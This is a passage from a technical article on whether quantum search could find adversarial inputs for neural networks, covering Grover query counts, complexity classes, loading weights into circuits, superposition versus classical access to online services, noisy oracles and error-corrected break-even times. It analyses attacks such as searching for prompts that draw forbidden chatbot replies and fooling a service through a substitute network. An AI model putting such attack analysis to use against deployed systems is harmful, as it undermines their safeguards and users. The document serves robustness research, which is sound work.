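The table shows four perturbation budgets, each with exactly one failing candidate.

| What the attacker may change | Candidates | Grover queries |
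|---|---|---|
| Twenty black-and-white pixels, each flipped or left alone | 2²⁰ | about 2¹⁰ |
| Twenty tokens added to a chatbot request | about 2³¹² | about 2¹⁵⁶ |
| A 28 × 28 grey image, each pixel by at most one shade | about 2¹²⁴³ | about 2⁶²¹ |
| A 32 × 32 colour image, each colour value by at most eight steps | about 2¹²⁵⁵⁷ | about 2⁶²⁷⁸ |

A token is a word or part of a word. The second row is based on a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which gives 50,000²⁰ possible additions. The colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at each pixel. Each value can stay the same or move up to eight steps in either direction, which gives 17 options per value and 17³⁰⁷² possible images.

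A quantum computer that could run a billion queries per second on the chatbot would still need about 3 × 10³⁰ years for the search in the second row. Because of the √S limit, finishing within a year would take nearly 10⁶¹ such computers, which is far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth.

Dozier and colleagues describe a quadratic speedup as doubling the number of input bits that a search can handle. An attacker who can run 2⁶⁰ classical tests could try every allowed change to 14 of the colour image's 3,072 values. With the same number of quantum queries, the attacker could cover 29 values, which would still leave nearly all of the image unexplored. For the chatbot, the number of tokens would rise from three to seven.

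These figures would greatly overstate the computation needed for an ordinary attack, because most networks fail on many inputs and the amount of computation depends on N/M. The exponents in the table apply when only one input in the whole budget causes a failure, a case a developer has to rule out before calling a network safe.

### Where quantum computers stand among the complexity classes

Dozier and colleagues also compare Grover's algorithm with a nondeterministic Turing machine, an imaginary computer that actually checks all the candidates in parallel and reports whether any succeeds. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems that such a machine could solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Equivalently, these are the problems where a proposed solution is quick to check. One example is whether a given network has an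 adversarial input within a given budget, since running the network once checks any proposed change.

BPP contains the problems that a classical computer with access to random numbers can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third, and BQP is the same class for quantum computers. If a quantum computer could explore every input at once and report any success, BQP would contain NP. Nobody has proved whether it does.

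Bennett and colleagues place BQP between two classical classes, BPP and PSPACE. BQP contains BPP because a quantum computer can do whatever a classical one can, and it lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems that a classical computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. A classical computer can therefore reproduce any efficient quantum computation, though it may take exponentially longer. Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, draw from this the rule of thumb that a quantum computer is at most as powerful as a classical computer with exponentially more time, and that its advantage is usually only quadratic. No one has proved that BQP is larger than BPP, since a proof would also settle the old question of whether PSPACE is larger than P, the class of problems that a classical computer can solve in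 polynomial time. Researchers nevertheless expect quantum computers to solve more problems efficiently than classical ones, though Spiropulu and Neven add that some problems will remain too hard even for quantum computers.

The search for adversarial inputs is among the hardest problems in NP for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type of artificial neuron that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper *Reluplex* that deciding whether such a network can violate a stated property is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also solve every other problem in NP quickly.

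A simplified version of the argument shows how a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each pixel is 0 or 1, and the puzzle is a list of conditions such as "pixel 1 is on, or pixel 2 is off, or pixel 3 is on". A neuron that computes max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) outputs 1 if this condition is broken and 0 if it holds. The network has one such neuron for each condition, adds up their outputs, and gives the wrong label only if the total is 0. Anyone who finds an adversarial input for this network has therefore solved the puzzle. Every problem in NP can be rewritten as a puzzle of this type, so if a quantum computer could quickly find adversarial inputs for every network, all of NP would be inside BQP.

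However, NP-completeness describes the worst case. Training doesn't normally produce networks that encode difficult logic puzzles, and classical attacks often find adversarial inputs within seconds. The result makes a fast method for all networks very unlikely, but it is little help in judging how hard a particular network is to attack.

### What the limits leave open

The √N limit applies to black-box algorithms, which can only run the network and look at the result. Zalka states this restriction explicitly and says that analysing how a function works will often reveal the answer quickly. An attacker who has the weights can do such an analysis, as classical gradient attacks already do. Bennett and colleagues likewise say their proof rules out only black-box methods for solving NP-complete problems in polynomial time on a quantum computer, not methods that use the problem's structure.

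The open question is whether a neural network has the kind of structure that a quantum computer can exploit. In most known exponential speedups, as Aaronson and Ambainis (2009) explain in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, the data are guaranteed in advance to obey some strict rule. Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers, for example, relies on a very long sequence that repeats at regular intervals. Interference can pick out the length of the interval because the whole sequence follows the same pattern.

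Without such a rule, the possible gains are much smaller. Aaronson and Ambainis cite a theorem about yes-or-no questions on a list, such as a record of whether the network fails on each candidate. If an algorithm has to answer correctly for every conceivable list, a classical computer needs at most about the sixth power of the number of queries a quantum computer needs. They also proved a limit of roughly the seventh power for problems that stay the same when someone shuffles the items and relabels their values, even if the algorithm knows some rule in advance. These results suggest that an exponential speedup would have to use relations between candidates, such as two images differing in only one pixel.

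Trained networks have structure in the sense that they can produce only a tiny share of the possible failure patterns. With forty pixels to flip, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates and therefore 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion possible patterns. A network with ten million 32-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 320 million different settings, so networks of that design can produce at most that many patterns. A theorem about most patterns may therefore not apply to any that these networks produce. But a speedup also requires a regularity that interference can pick out, such as the period in Shor's algorithm, and nobody appears to have found one in the failure patterns of trained networks.

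Theorists don't yet know how much structure a large speedup requires. A conjecture from around 1999 holds that a classical algorithm can imitate any quantum algorithm on most patterns, with only polynomially more queries. The general conjecture remains open, but Blanc and colleagues proved it in August 2026 for quantum algorithms that query in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Their result also implies that an exponential speedup on unstructured problems of this kind would need a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the number of queries. This would require a very long circuit, which Blanc and colleagues consider infeasible for the foreseeable future because of the overheads of error correction.

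The conjecture covers algorithms that give a yes-or-no answer, whereas an attacker wants the adversarial input itself. The difference matters because Blanc and colleagues also cite Yamakawa and Zhandry's proof of an exponential quantum advantage for a search problem built on a random function. The goal in that problem is to find a string whose parts satisfy many conditions together, so it has more structure than a search for marked items in a list. The speed of Grover's algorithm does not determine whether any neural network could have adversarial inputs that are similarly hard for classical computers to find and easy for quantum ones.

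## What has to be put into the quantum computer, and what can be read out?

To search for adversarial inputs, a quantum computer needs one photograph or prompt, the network's weights, and a rule for recognising a failure. It generates the candidate changes itself, and each search returns one of them. Someone who has the weights can supply these inputs from an ordinary computer attached to the quantum one. A customer of an online service can't, because the service turns every request into ordinary bits before the network runs.

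### The candidates need no loading

Critics of quantum machine learning often object that loading a large dataset into a quantum computer cancels the gain from processing it there. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* raises this problem for Grover searches that tune a network's training, where a single test may measure the loss over the whole training set.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to the search for adversarial inputs. The twenty-pixel search needs twenty one-qubit gates to produce its million candidates, and forty gates produce a trillion. The original image is also small. An MNIST digit with 256 shades of grey takes 784 × 8 = 6,272 bits, which the operator enters by flipping the qubits that should hold a 1. The remaining input is the network's weights, which can number in the millions or billions.

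### Two ways to supply the weights

The simpler way is to build the weights into the circuit. In most of today's quantum computers, a gate is an operation such as a laser or microwave pulse, sent by a classical controller. The weights can stay in the controller's ordinary memory and determine which gates it applies. Suppose a neuron multiplies a pixel value x by 5. In binary, 5 is 101, so the controller applies the gates that add x to 4x. For a weight of 6, or 110, it applies the gates that add 2x to 4x. The weights take up no qubits because only the pixel value is in superposition.

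Ten million eight-bit weights fill 10 megabytes of ordinary memory. The controller reads them twice in each round of Grover's algorithm, or 1,608 times in the twenty-pixel search, for a total of about 16 gigabytes. A laptop can read that much in seconds, but the arithmetic that the gates carry out takes longer.

This approach suits an image classifier because the classifier uses every weight in the same order on every input. The alternative is quantum random-access memory, or QRAM, which becomes useful when the candidate determines which number the computer needs next. *QRAM* (Jaques and Rattew, 2023) defines it as an operation that turns |i⟩|0⟩ into |i⟩|Tᵢ⟩, where i is an address and Tᵢ is the entry stored there. Given a superposition of addresses, the operation produces a superposition of addresses paired with their entries. Language models need such a lookup at their first step, when they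 replace each token with a row of numbers from a table, because a prompt in superposition puts the address of the row in superposition too.

Estimates of the resources QRAM needs differ greatly. *Quantum Sparse Recovery and Quantum Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) treats the time for one access to N entries as growing only with a power of log N, by analogy with ordinary memory. *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Statisticians and Data Scientists* (2021) gives a similar time per query but adds that the method needs about N extra qubits.

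Jaques and Rattew count the work done by the whole machine. An ordinary memory can direct a request to a single cell, but a superposition of addresses may involve every cell, so each access has to send a signal to all N cells. If a classical controller drives those N operations, its processors could often solve the user's problem just as fast by themselves. A passive memory, in which the signal travels without outside control, would avoid this work, but it would also rule out active error correction, so its parts would need extremely low error rates. They conclude that existing designs are unlikely to yield a passive memory that needs few resources at large sizes.

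This dispute matters little for a network whose weights are built into the circuit. An ordinary quantum circuit of about N gates can read an N-bit table in superposition, and Jaques and Rattew list algorithms that read tables of 2¹⁵ to 2²⁵ bits this way. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 768 eight-bit numbers for each token has a table of about 307 million bits, roughly nine times the top of that range. The larger table is a burden but does not rule out the approach. Mixture-of-experts models are harder because they divide most of their weights into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. A classical computer can skip the other blocks, but a quantum circuit has to provide for every block that some candidate input might select.

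QRAM would matter much more to a tester who wanted to search a billion stored photographs for one that the network gets wrong, because no simple rule generates those photographs. Grover's algorithm would need about 25,000 rounds, and each round would have to access all billion entries, for a total of 25 trillion accesses. A classical tester would read half a billion photographs on average. Reading a photograph takes much less work than running the network on it, so the quantum search might still use fewer total operations, but its advantage would be far smaller than its advantage in query count.

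### One qubit per bit, or one amplitude per pixel

The searches described so far use basis encoding, in which each bit of the input has its own qubit. Many papers on quantum machine learning instead use amplitude encoding, which stores a list of numbers as the amplitudes of a quantum state. *Hardening Quantum Machine Learning Against Adversaries* (Wiebe and Siva Kumar, 2017) describes both as ways to load training data into a quantum computer. Amplitude encoding needs far fewer qubits. Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes, enough for all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, whereas basis encoding takes 6,272 qubits, eight for each pixel.

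Grover's algorithm uses the amplitudes to make some candidates more likely than others, but amplitude encoding uses them to record how bright each pixel is. Adding the states of two amplitude-encoded images gives a single blended image, rather than the superposition containing both images that basis encoding would give. Ten qubits therefore hold only one image, and the oracle has no list of candidates to mark.

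A second register could number the candidates, with the ten qubits holding the picture for each number. The network would then have trouble telling similar pictures apart. Suppose every pixel in a grey image has shade 100, and a second image is made from it by turning half of the pixels one shade lighter and the other half one shade darker. The amplitude-encoded states of the two images are only 0.01 radians apart, and the best possible measurement on one copy identifies the right image 50.5% of the time. An attacker is looking for pairs like this, for which a classical network can give different answers because it receives the exact pixel values.

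Preparing an amplitude-encoded image also takes substantial computing resources in general, since Jaques and Rattew describe it as a slight generalisation of a QRAM access. Reading it out is hard too, because measuring the ten qubits gives the position of only one pixel, with brighter pixels more likely to be returned, and destroys the encoded image. With basis encoding, a single measurement returns every bit of the candidate.

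### Who can run the network on a superposition?

This question has also come up in cryptography. In *Superposition Attacks on Cryptographic Protocols*, Damgård, Funder and colleagues (2011) introduced attacks in which an adversary sends a system several queries in superposition. They found, for example, that a scheme for splitting a secret among several people tolerates only half as many dishonest members under such an attack.

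*Quantum Attacks without Superposition Queries* (2020) distinguishes two models of attack. In the Q1 model, the attacker has a quantum computer but exchanges only classical messages with the target. In the Q2 model, the attacker can also send the target superpositions. The paper describes Q2 as a very strong model and Q1 as more relevant in practice. Whether a system is secure can depend on which model applies. *Breaking Symmetric Cryptosystems using Quantum Period Finding* (2016) used superposition queries to break encryption methods that are provably secure against classical attacks.

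An attacker who has a network's weights can evaluate it on a superposition of inputs without the target's cooperation. *Quantum Cryptography Beyond Quantum Key Distribution* (2015) makes the same point about hash functions, which are public formulas that turn a file into a short fingerprint. Anyone who knows the formula can evaluate it on a superposition of files.

An online service belongs to the Q1 model. A request passes through routers and server memory that store definite bits, and storing a definite bit amounts to measuring it. If a customer sent a superposition of a million prompts, the first device to store the message would reduce it to one prompt, picked at random, and the customer would get one ordinary reply. *Quantum Search with Noisy Oracle* (Rosmanis, 2023) states that a quantum query followed by complete dephasing, which removes all interference between candidates, is exactly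 equivalent to a classical query. A company that ran its model on quantum hardware could restore this protection by measuring incoming requests, a countermeasure that *Dispelling Myths on Superposition Attacks* (2020) describes.

The customer can still use a quantum computer offline by training a substitute network on the service's replies and searching for inputs that fool the substitute. Only some of those inputs will also fool the real network. If one in twenty does, the customer needs about twenty quantum searches and twenty queries to the service, in addition to the queries used for training.

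### Could ordinary replies be turned into an oracle?

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) introduces quantum oracle sketching, which builds superposition queries from classical data that arrive one item at a time. Each item is a pair, x and f(x). The computer rotates the phase of candidate x by a small angle proportional to f(x), then discards the pair. After enough random samples, the rotations for each candidate with f(x) = 1 add up to about half a turn, which is the sign flip that Grover's algorithm needs. An attacker with customer access to a service might therefore be able to query it on random inputs and build the oracle from its replies.

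This method doesn't help with search. Let f(x) be 1 if the network fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Harmless inputs then cause no rotation, so by the time a reply changes the quantum state, the attacker has already found an adversarial input and could stop. The method would also need far too many replies. Zhao and colleagues prove that Q queries with a total error of ε take about NQ²/ε replies, and that this scaling is the best possible. The 804 queries of the twenty-pixel search would take nearly 700 billion replies even before dividing by ε, whereas testing the combinations in random order takes about 524,000.

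Zhao and colleagues prove an exponential advantage in memory, but it depends on a better than quadratic speedup in queries. A classical machine that uses the same number of samples needs memory of at least about C/Q², where C is the number of classical queries and Q is the number of quantum queries. For Grover's algorithm, C is proportional to Q², so the bound guarantees no memory advantage.

Sketching wouldn't help with the weights either. For a network with ten million weights that is run 1,608 times, a circuit with built-in weights reads 16 billion numbers and uses them exactly. By the NQ²/ε formula, sketching would need more than 10¹³ samples, and the result would be approximate. Sketching is better suited to streams of data too large to store. In simulations on film reviews and gene activity, Zhao and colleagues estimated that fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits could replace classical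 memories four to six orders of magnitude larger.

Markidis (2026) notes in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* that each oracle call in the standard construction also needs fresh samples, and that the quantum state has to survive while they arrive. Markidis tested a version that compiles the samples into a circuit beforehand, which gives up the guaranteed memory advantage, and found that the circuits were still too deep for current machines.

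### Random replies and faulty oracles

Both a chatbot's random word choices and hardware errors can make the oracle mark different candidates from one round to the next. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* bases its warning about random tests on a theorem by Regev and Schiff, which describes faults like those in hardware. A chatbot's random choices are easier to deal with than such faults.

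*Impossibility of a Quantum Speed-up with a Faulty Oracle* (Regev and Schiff, 2012) studies an oracle that does nothing with probability p and otherwise works perfectly. If the oracle skips its sign flip in one round, the reflections about the mean on either side of it cancel. The later reflections then act in the opposite order, so the arrow turns backwards until the next fault reverses its direction again.

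With p = 1/2, the arrow wanders at random and takes about d² steps to cover a distance of d steps. The 804 rounds of the twenty-pixel search become about 646,000, more than the average for a classical search. Regev and Schiff prove that every quantum algorithm for this search needs more than pN/(10(1 − p)) queries. With forty pixels and a fault rate of 1%, that means at least 1.1 billion queries, compared with 824,000 rounds on a perfect machine.

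Rosmanis proves a similar limit for noise that erases the query registers with probability p. The search takes about pN queries, or √N if that is larger. A computer can get close to this limit by running Grover's algorithm for about 1/p rounds, checking the result, and starting again. The speedup over classical search is therefore at most a constant multiple of 1/p, however large the search space. Keeping the full square-root speedup requires a fault rate of at most about 1/√N per query. For forty pixels, this means that a run of the entire network must fail no more than about once in a million times. A follow-up note, *Addendum to "Quantum Search with Noisy Oracle"* (2024), shows that noise on a single query qubit is enough to remove the speedup if it occurs both before and after each query.

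These results don't rule out a search by someone who has the weights. Regev and Schiff say that their theorem applies only to a true black box. If the oracle is a circuit, error correction can protect its gates along with the rest of the computation and restore the speedup. Even with a faulty black box, quantum computers can keep some advantage on problems where their speedup is larger. Lolck, Mančinska and Paraashar (2024), in *Quantum Advantage with Faulty Oracle*, show how to convert any algorithm with q queries into a fault-resistant one with roughly q³, which preserves some advantage if the original speedup is better than cubic, but Grover's is only quadratic.

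Fixing the chatbot's random seed holds its choices constant, so the oracle marks the same prompts in every round. However, the search then finds prompts that make the chatbot fail with that seed, and the deployed chatbot will use other seeds.

Suppose ten prompts in a billion draw a forbidden reply nine times out of ten, and every other prompt does so once in a million tries. With one fixed seed, the oracle marks about nine of the reliable prompts and a thousand of the others. A search takes about 780 rounds, but only one result in 112 is a reliable prompt, so the attacker needs about 87,000 rounds on average to find one and has to test each result with fresh seeds. The attacker can use less computation by running the chatbot with three fixed seeds in every query and marking only the prompts that draw a forbidden reply at least twice, which excludes nearly all of the unreliable ones. The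 search then takes about 8,000 rounds, each three times as long, or the equivalent of 24,000 original rounds.

Høyer, Mosca and de Wolf, in *Quantum Search on Bounded-Error Inputs*, prove more generally that if the test on each candidate is right at least nine times in ten, a search needs only a constant multiple of √N runs of the test. Repeating the test on every candidate and taking a majority vote would multiply the number of runs by about log N. Their algorithm avoids this by alternately amplifying everything that the test reports as a failure and rechecking those reports to remove false alarms.

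*Quantum Algorithm for Lexicographically Minimal String Rotation* (2020) notes that an oracle that sometimes errs can represent any randomised classical algorithm, which would include a chatbot. The quantum computer must make the random choices reversibly so that it can undo them. *Quantum algorithms for optimizers* (2024) distinguishes errors from such subroutines, which leave the speedup intact, from hardware noise, which can destroy it. The test must also have a clear right answer for every prompt, which it lacks for a prompt that draws a forbidden reply half the time. Fixing the chatbot's random seed does not reduce hardware noise or give superposition access to a remote service.

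### One answer per search

A single search is enough for an attacker, but not for a developer who wants to retrain the network on many failures. One measurement cannot return them all, because n qubits can yield at most n bits of information. Zhao and colleagues handle this limit by using many measurements to build a compact classical model that predicts labels. Their approach relies on the classification rule having a simple structure, and a list of scattered failures may not have one.

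The number of rounds needed to collect k different failures depends on M, the total number of failures that exist. If M is much larger than k, repeats are rare and about k separate searches are enough, each taking (π/4)√(N/M) rounds. Suppose a million of the forty-pixel combinations fail and the developer wants 10,000 of them. The quantum computer needs about 8.2 million rounds, or 16 million runs of the network's circuit, while random classical testing takes about 11 billion runs. Quantum search therefore reduces the number of runs by a factor of about 670, the same as for finding a single failure.

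Collecting every failure is harder because the last ones are rare. Miranskyy's approach needs 41,500 rounds to collect 100 failures in the twenty-pixel problem. The developer can reduce this number by having the oracle compare each input with a list of known failures and leave those unmarked. When j failures remain, the next search takes about (π/4)√(N/j) rounds. Adding these up for j from M down to M − k + 1 gives the number of rounds needed to collect k failures. Collecting all 100 takes about 15,000 rounds, or 30,000 runs of the circuit.

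A classical search needs about 1,038,000 runs on average to find the same 100 failures. This is 35 times as many as the quantum search needs, compared with 65 times as many for the first failure alone. These figures assume that the developer knows M, the number of failures. Otherwise each search takes longer, and the developer can never be certain that the list is complete.

Even a short list can be useful, because Grover's algorithm returns every failure with equal probability. The results of repeated searches are therefore a random sample, provided that the oracle keeps marking failures that have already been found. If 30 out of 100 results involve the same pixel, that pixel is probably involved in between 20% and 40% of all failures. Gradient attacks favour failures that are easy to reach from their starting points, so their results can't support this kind of estimate. Amplitude amplification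 has a similar bias, because it returns each failure in proportion to how often the guessing procedure would produce it.

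## How long would a quantum search take on an error-corrected machine?

A quantum search needs far fewer queries than a classical one, but each query takes far longer. Under error-correction assumptions that Google researchers published in 2020, a quantum search on a very small digit classifier would have to run for about 100 days before it overtook one classical processor core, and about 280 years before it overtook a thousand cores. The quantum machine would need about two years to run a standard photograph classifier on a single input.

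### Turning a network into a reversible circuit

Networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, but many work almost as well with eight-bit whole numbers, which need far fewer quantum gates. The circuit then has to reproduce the forward pass, the calculation from input to label.

Addition works column by column, as on paper. Computing each column's carry takes one AND, so adding two n-bit numbers takes about n Toffoli gates. The carries occupy spare qubits that the circuit must clear afterwards. A known method clears each one without further Toffoli gates by measuring it in a way that reveals nothing about the candidate.

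Multiplying by a fixed weight takes one shifted addition for every 1 in the weight's binary form. An eight-bit weight contains four 1s on average. A neuron's running total may be 20 to 25 bits long, so each addition takes about that many Toffoli gates. Multiplying one input by its weight and adding the result to the total therefore takes about 100 Toffoli gates.

The neuron then applies its activation function. A rectified linear unit uses one Toffoli gate per output bit to copy the total into fresh qubits if the sign bit is positive. For an eight-bit output, that adds eight gates, which is negligible compared with the thousands used to compute the total. The exponentials in a language model are harder to compute because the circuit has to approximate them with lookup tables or further multiplications.

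Rectified linear units also increase the number of qubits. They turn every negative total into 0, so the output doesn't determine the input, and the circuit has to keep the total until it can undo the step. The simplest design gives each layer its own qubits, keeps every value until it has marked the failing candidates, and then runs the computation backwards. ResNet-50, a widely used photograph classifier with 50 layers, produces roughly ten million intermediate values per image. At eight bits each, storing them would take about 80 million error-corrected qubits.

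A designer can save qubits by repeating some of the work. With four layers, the simple design runs eight layer circuits, four forwards and four backwards, and stores all four layers at once. Alternatively, the computer could run layers 1 and 2, erase layer 1 by running its circuit backwards from the input, and continue with layers 3 and 4. This design stores at most three layers at a time but needs ten runs, because the computer has to recreate layer 1 on the way back.

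Reeves, Sopkin and Searles (2026), in *The Cost of a Real Grover Oracle*, worked through the same kind of design for a much smaller program. Their oracle searches for the hidden number from which the video game Minecraft generates a world. It runs each 32-bit candidate through the game's random-number generator and checks whether the result would put a shipwreck where a player found one. Their first version used general-purpose addition between registers and needed 467 qubits and 2,038,804 two-qubit gates. Building the generator's constants into the gates reduced this to 275 qubits and 48,896 gates.

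A network's weights are fixed constants too, so a circuit for the network can use the same idea, but probably without the same 42-fold reduction. The improved Minecraft circuit relies on rotations by small angles, and an error-corrected machine must build each rotation from many other gates. Reeves and colleagues counted two-qubit gates before error correction, so their figures don't translate directly into Toffoli counts. They also faced the choice between storage and repetition, because a circuit that checks several shipwrecks at once can either store the intermediate results for each in separate qubits or reuse the same qubits and recompute some of them.

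### Toffoli counts for two networks

One example is a binarised digit classifier, in which every signal and weight takes one of two values. It has 784 black-and-white pixels, 64 hidden neurons and ten outputs, which makes 50,816 connections. Multiplying by a fixed binary weight either flips a bit or leaves it alone, so it takes no Toffoli gates. Each neuron then counts how many of its inputs are 1, which takes about one Toffoli gate per input. Thresholds and the final comparison add roughly a thousand more. Each round of Grover's algorithm runs the circuit forwards and backwards, so it takes about 100,000 Toffoli gates, although clearing qubits by measurement might save up to half of them.

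ResNet-50 performs about four billion multiplications per image. If each multiplication takes 100 Toffoli gates, one forward pass takes about 4 × 10¹¹ gates, and a full round takes twice as many. These are rough, illustrative estimates, but more efficient arithmetic would have to reduce the gate counts by many orders of magnitude to change the conclusions below.

### Why each gate takes so long

Without error correction, a search of useful length would almost certainly fail. Stoudenmire and Waintal (2023), in *Opening the Black Box Inside Grover's Algorithm*, calculate that if each round scrambles the state with probability λ, the chance of success after k rounds is multiplied by about e^(−λk). The forty-pixel search takes 824,000 rounds. To succeed half the time on the digit classifier, it would need an error rate of at most about one in 120 billion Toffoli gates. Present-day gates fail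 at least ten million times as often.

The leading method for correcting errors on superconducting machines is the surface code, which stores each reliable qubit in a square grid of physical qubits and measures the grid repeatedly to detect errors. The width of the grid is roughly the code distance, d. If physical gates fail once in a thousand operations, increasing d by two makes errors in the reliable qubit about ten times rarer, so a longer search needs only a moderately larger grid. The formula in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* gives about 3,500 physical qubits per reliable qubit at d = 30. At that rate, the simple ResNet-50 design would need about 280 billion physical qubits just to hold its intermediate values.

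The surface code has no direct way to perform a Toffoli gate. The machine first distills a special quantum state from noisier ones in a separate area called a factory, then uses up that state to perform the gate. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020), Babbush, McClean and colleagues estimate that this takes 5.5 × d measurement cycles of about one microsecond each, or roughly 170 microseconds at d = 30. A classical processor completes half a million clock cycles in that time. For trapped-ion machines, whose basic operations are slower, they estimate 17 milliseconds per Toffoli gate.

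### The break-even time

Suppose a quantum search needs M rounds that take t_Q each, and a classical search needs M² tests that take t_C each. If the classical side divides its tests among S processors, the running times are

T_Q = M × t_Q and T_C = M² × t_C / S.

They are equal when M = S × t_Q / t_C. Substituting this into the first formula gives the break-even time,

T* = S × t_Q² / t_C.

For any shorter search, the classical processors finish first. The quantum time is squared because a slower oracle makes each round longer and also increases the number of rounds needed before the quantum search's better scaling compensates for its slower rounds.

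Babbush and colleagues assume that one classical clock cycle, 330 picoseconds, does the work of one Toffoli gate. For an oracle of G Toffoli gates, the break-even time T* is then about 88 × G × S seconds. With an oracle of only 100 gates, the quantum search breaks even after 2.4 hours against one core (S = 1) and after about a year against 3,000 cores (S = 3,000). They chose 3,000 because error correction would probably occupy thousands of classical processors anyway, and those could work on the problem instead.

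The assumption about clock cycles favours the quantum computer, as the paper's worked example shows. For an optimisation problem with 512 variables, one quantum step takes about 2,600 Toffoli gates, or 440 milliseconds, while a well-written classical program takes 7 nanoseconds per step. The quantum computer would have to run for 320 days to break even with one classical core. The 88-second formula would have given less than three days.

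For the digit classifier, one round takes 17 seconds, and the formula gives the 100 days and 280 years stated at the start. The next table uses the same timings for searches with exactly one failing combination, and its classical figures are averages.

| Pixels the attacker may flip | Quantum computer | One core | A thousand cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.8 hours | 17 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
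| 40 | 162 days | 210 days | 5 hours |
| 60 | 450 years | 600,000 years | 600 years |

At sixty pixels, the quantum computer is faster than a thousand cores, but it still takes four and a half centuries. An attacker could shorten the smaller searches by calculating in advance what the unchanged pixels contribute to each neuron. That would help both machines about equally, so it wouldn't change which one is faster.

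Real processors would be considerably faster than the table suggests. They can combine 64 binary signals with their weights in one instruction, so the digit classifier might take 2,000 clock cycles instead of 100,000. One core would then finish the forty-pixel search in about four days, and the break-even time against that core would rise from 100 days to about 14 years.

A buyer of computing time might reasonably want an answer within two weeks. Under the 88-second formula, a quantum search could beat a single core in that time only if its oracle contained at most about 14,000 Toffoli gates. To beat a thousand cores, the oracle could contain at most 14, which is too few to add two 16-bit numbers.

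### How rare do failures have to be?

The break-even number of rounds is about 515,000 × S for a network of any size, because G cancels out of t_Q / t_C. The quantum search is therefore faster than one core only if a classical search would need more than about 270 billion tries. For a thousand cores, that threshold is a million times higher.

The same threshold applies to amplitude amplification, in which the oracle contains an entire classical attack. An attack that succeeds once in 10,000 tries needs 157 uses with amplification, 64 times fewer than without it. But each use takes about 515,000 times longer, so the amplified attack is about 8,000 times slower than repeating the original on one core. Each round also takes longer because the oracle is larger. If an attack takes forty gradient steps, and each step needs about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass, the oracle grows 120-fold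 and so does the break-even time.

Comparing machines by price instead of by core raises the threshold further. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* estimates that one dollar buys about 10⁵ error-corrected gate operations on a superconducting machine and about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations on an Nvidia H100 graphics card. Per dollar, the quantum computer is slower by a factor of 10¹³. Solving 10¹³ × √N = N gives a threshold of N = 10²⁶ candidates. The paper uses a lower threshold of 10²⁴ in its forecast for hyperparameter search, in which developers look for the best settings for training a network. The largest such search its authors knew of had tried several hundred settings.

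These figures favor the quantum computer in one respect, because they count a floating-point operation as one quantum gate when it would take many. For ResNet-50, one Grover round would take more than four years if the Toffoli gates ran one after another. An H100 running at its quoted peak speed could process an image in about four microseconds. The break-even time against that one card is about 10¹⁴ years, or 10,000 times the age of the universe.

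### Which improvements would change the result?

Faster gates would help most, because the break-even time falls with the square of gate speed. Babbush and colleagues consider machines 10, 100 and 1,000 times faster than their baseline. On these machines, the break-even time for the digit classifier against a thousand cores would fall from 280 years to 2.8 years, ten days and 2.4 hours respectively.

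They suggest that ten factories working together might make Toffoli gates ten times faster. A 100-fold speedup would make Toffoli gates about as fast as the simpler gates in the surface code. A 1,000-fold speedup would probably require a breakthrough, because the machine has to wait for a measurement result before it can finish each Toffoli gate.

More accurate physical qubits would help less. If their error rate fell from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, a code distance of about 15 would give the same protection as 30 does now. Each Toffoli gate would take half as long, so the break-even time would fall by a factor of four. Halving the number of Toffoli gates in the circuit for the same network would have the same effect. Switching to a network half the size would only halve the break-even time, because the classical search would speed up too.

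The ResNet-50 estimate assumes one Toffoli gate at a time, which is pessimistic for a very large machine. The multiplications within a layer don't depend on one another, so the machine could perform many of them at once. If a forward pass took 15,000 successive steps, with about 27 million Toffoli gates in each, a round would last about five seconds, and the break-even time against one H100 would be only about ten weeks. However, anyone who could pay for a machine that runs tens of millions of Toffoli gates at once could also afford many graphics cards, and a thousand of them would push the break-even time back to about 200 years.

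A larger speedup in the number of queries would matter more than any of these changes. If a quantum algorithm needed only the cube root of the classical number of tests, a search on the digit classifier would break even against a thousand cores after 4.5 days. With a fourth root, it would break even in less than four hours. Only an algorithm that exploits the network's structure could achieve either speedup.

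*Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* forecasts that the growth rate of physical qubits will hardly affect when Grover's algorithm becomes worthwhile, because running time is the tighter limit. Ivezic (2026), in *Five Tests for Genuine Quantum Advantage, From Huang, Choi, McClean, and Preskill*, notes that estimates of the machine needed to break a common encryption key by factoring have fallen below a million physical qubits, though nobody has built such a machine. This progress is a poor guide to progress on search, because factoring has an exponential speedup that makes up for slow gates on problems of moderate size.

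Current hardware is far from either task. Superconducting machines have only recently become accurate enough for the surface code to reduce errors. Reeves and colleagues tested versions of their Minecraft oracle with shorter numbers on IBM and Quantinuum processors. They measured how much a single Grover round raised the probability of the right answers. On the IBM machines, the result depended heavily on how the software mapped the circuit onto the chip.

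### Does access to the circuit remove the speedup?

The physicists Stoudenmire and Waintal argue that the usual comparison is unfair. Anyone who programs an oracle into a quantum computer must have its circuit, they say, so a classical algorithm should be allowed to use it too. Their 2023 preprint, originally titled *Grover's Algorithm Offers No Quantum Advantage*, presented a classical algorithm that finds the marked item by simulating the oracle's circuit.

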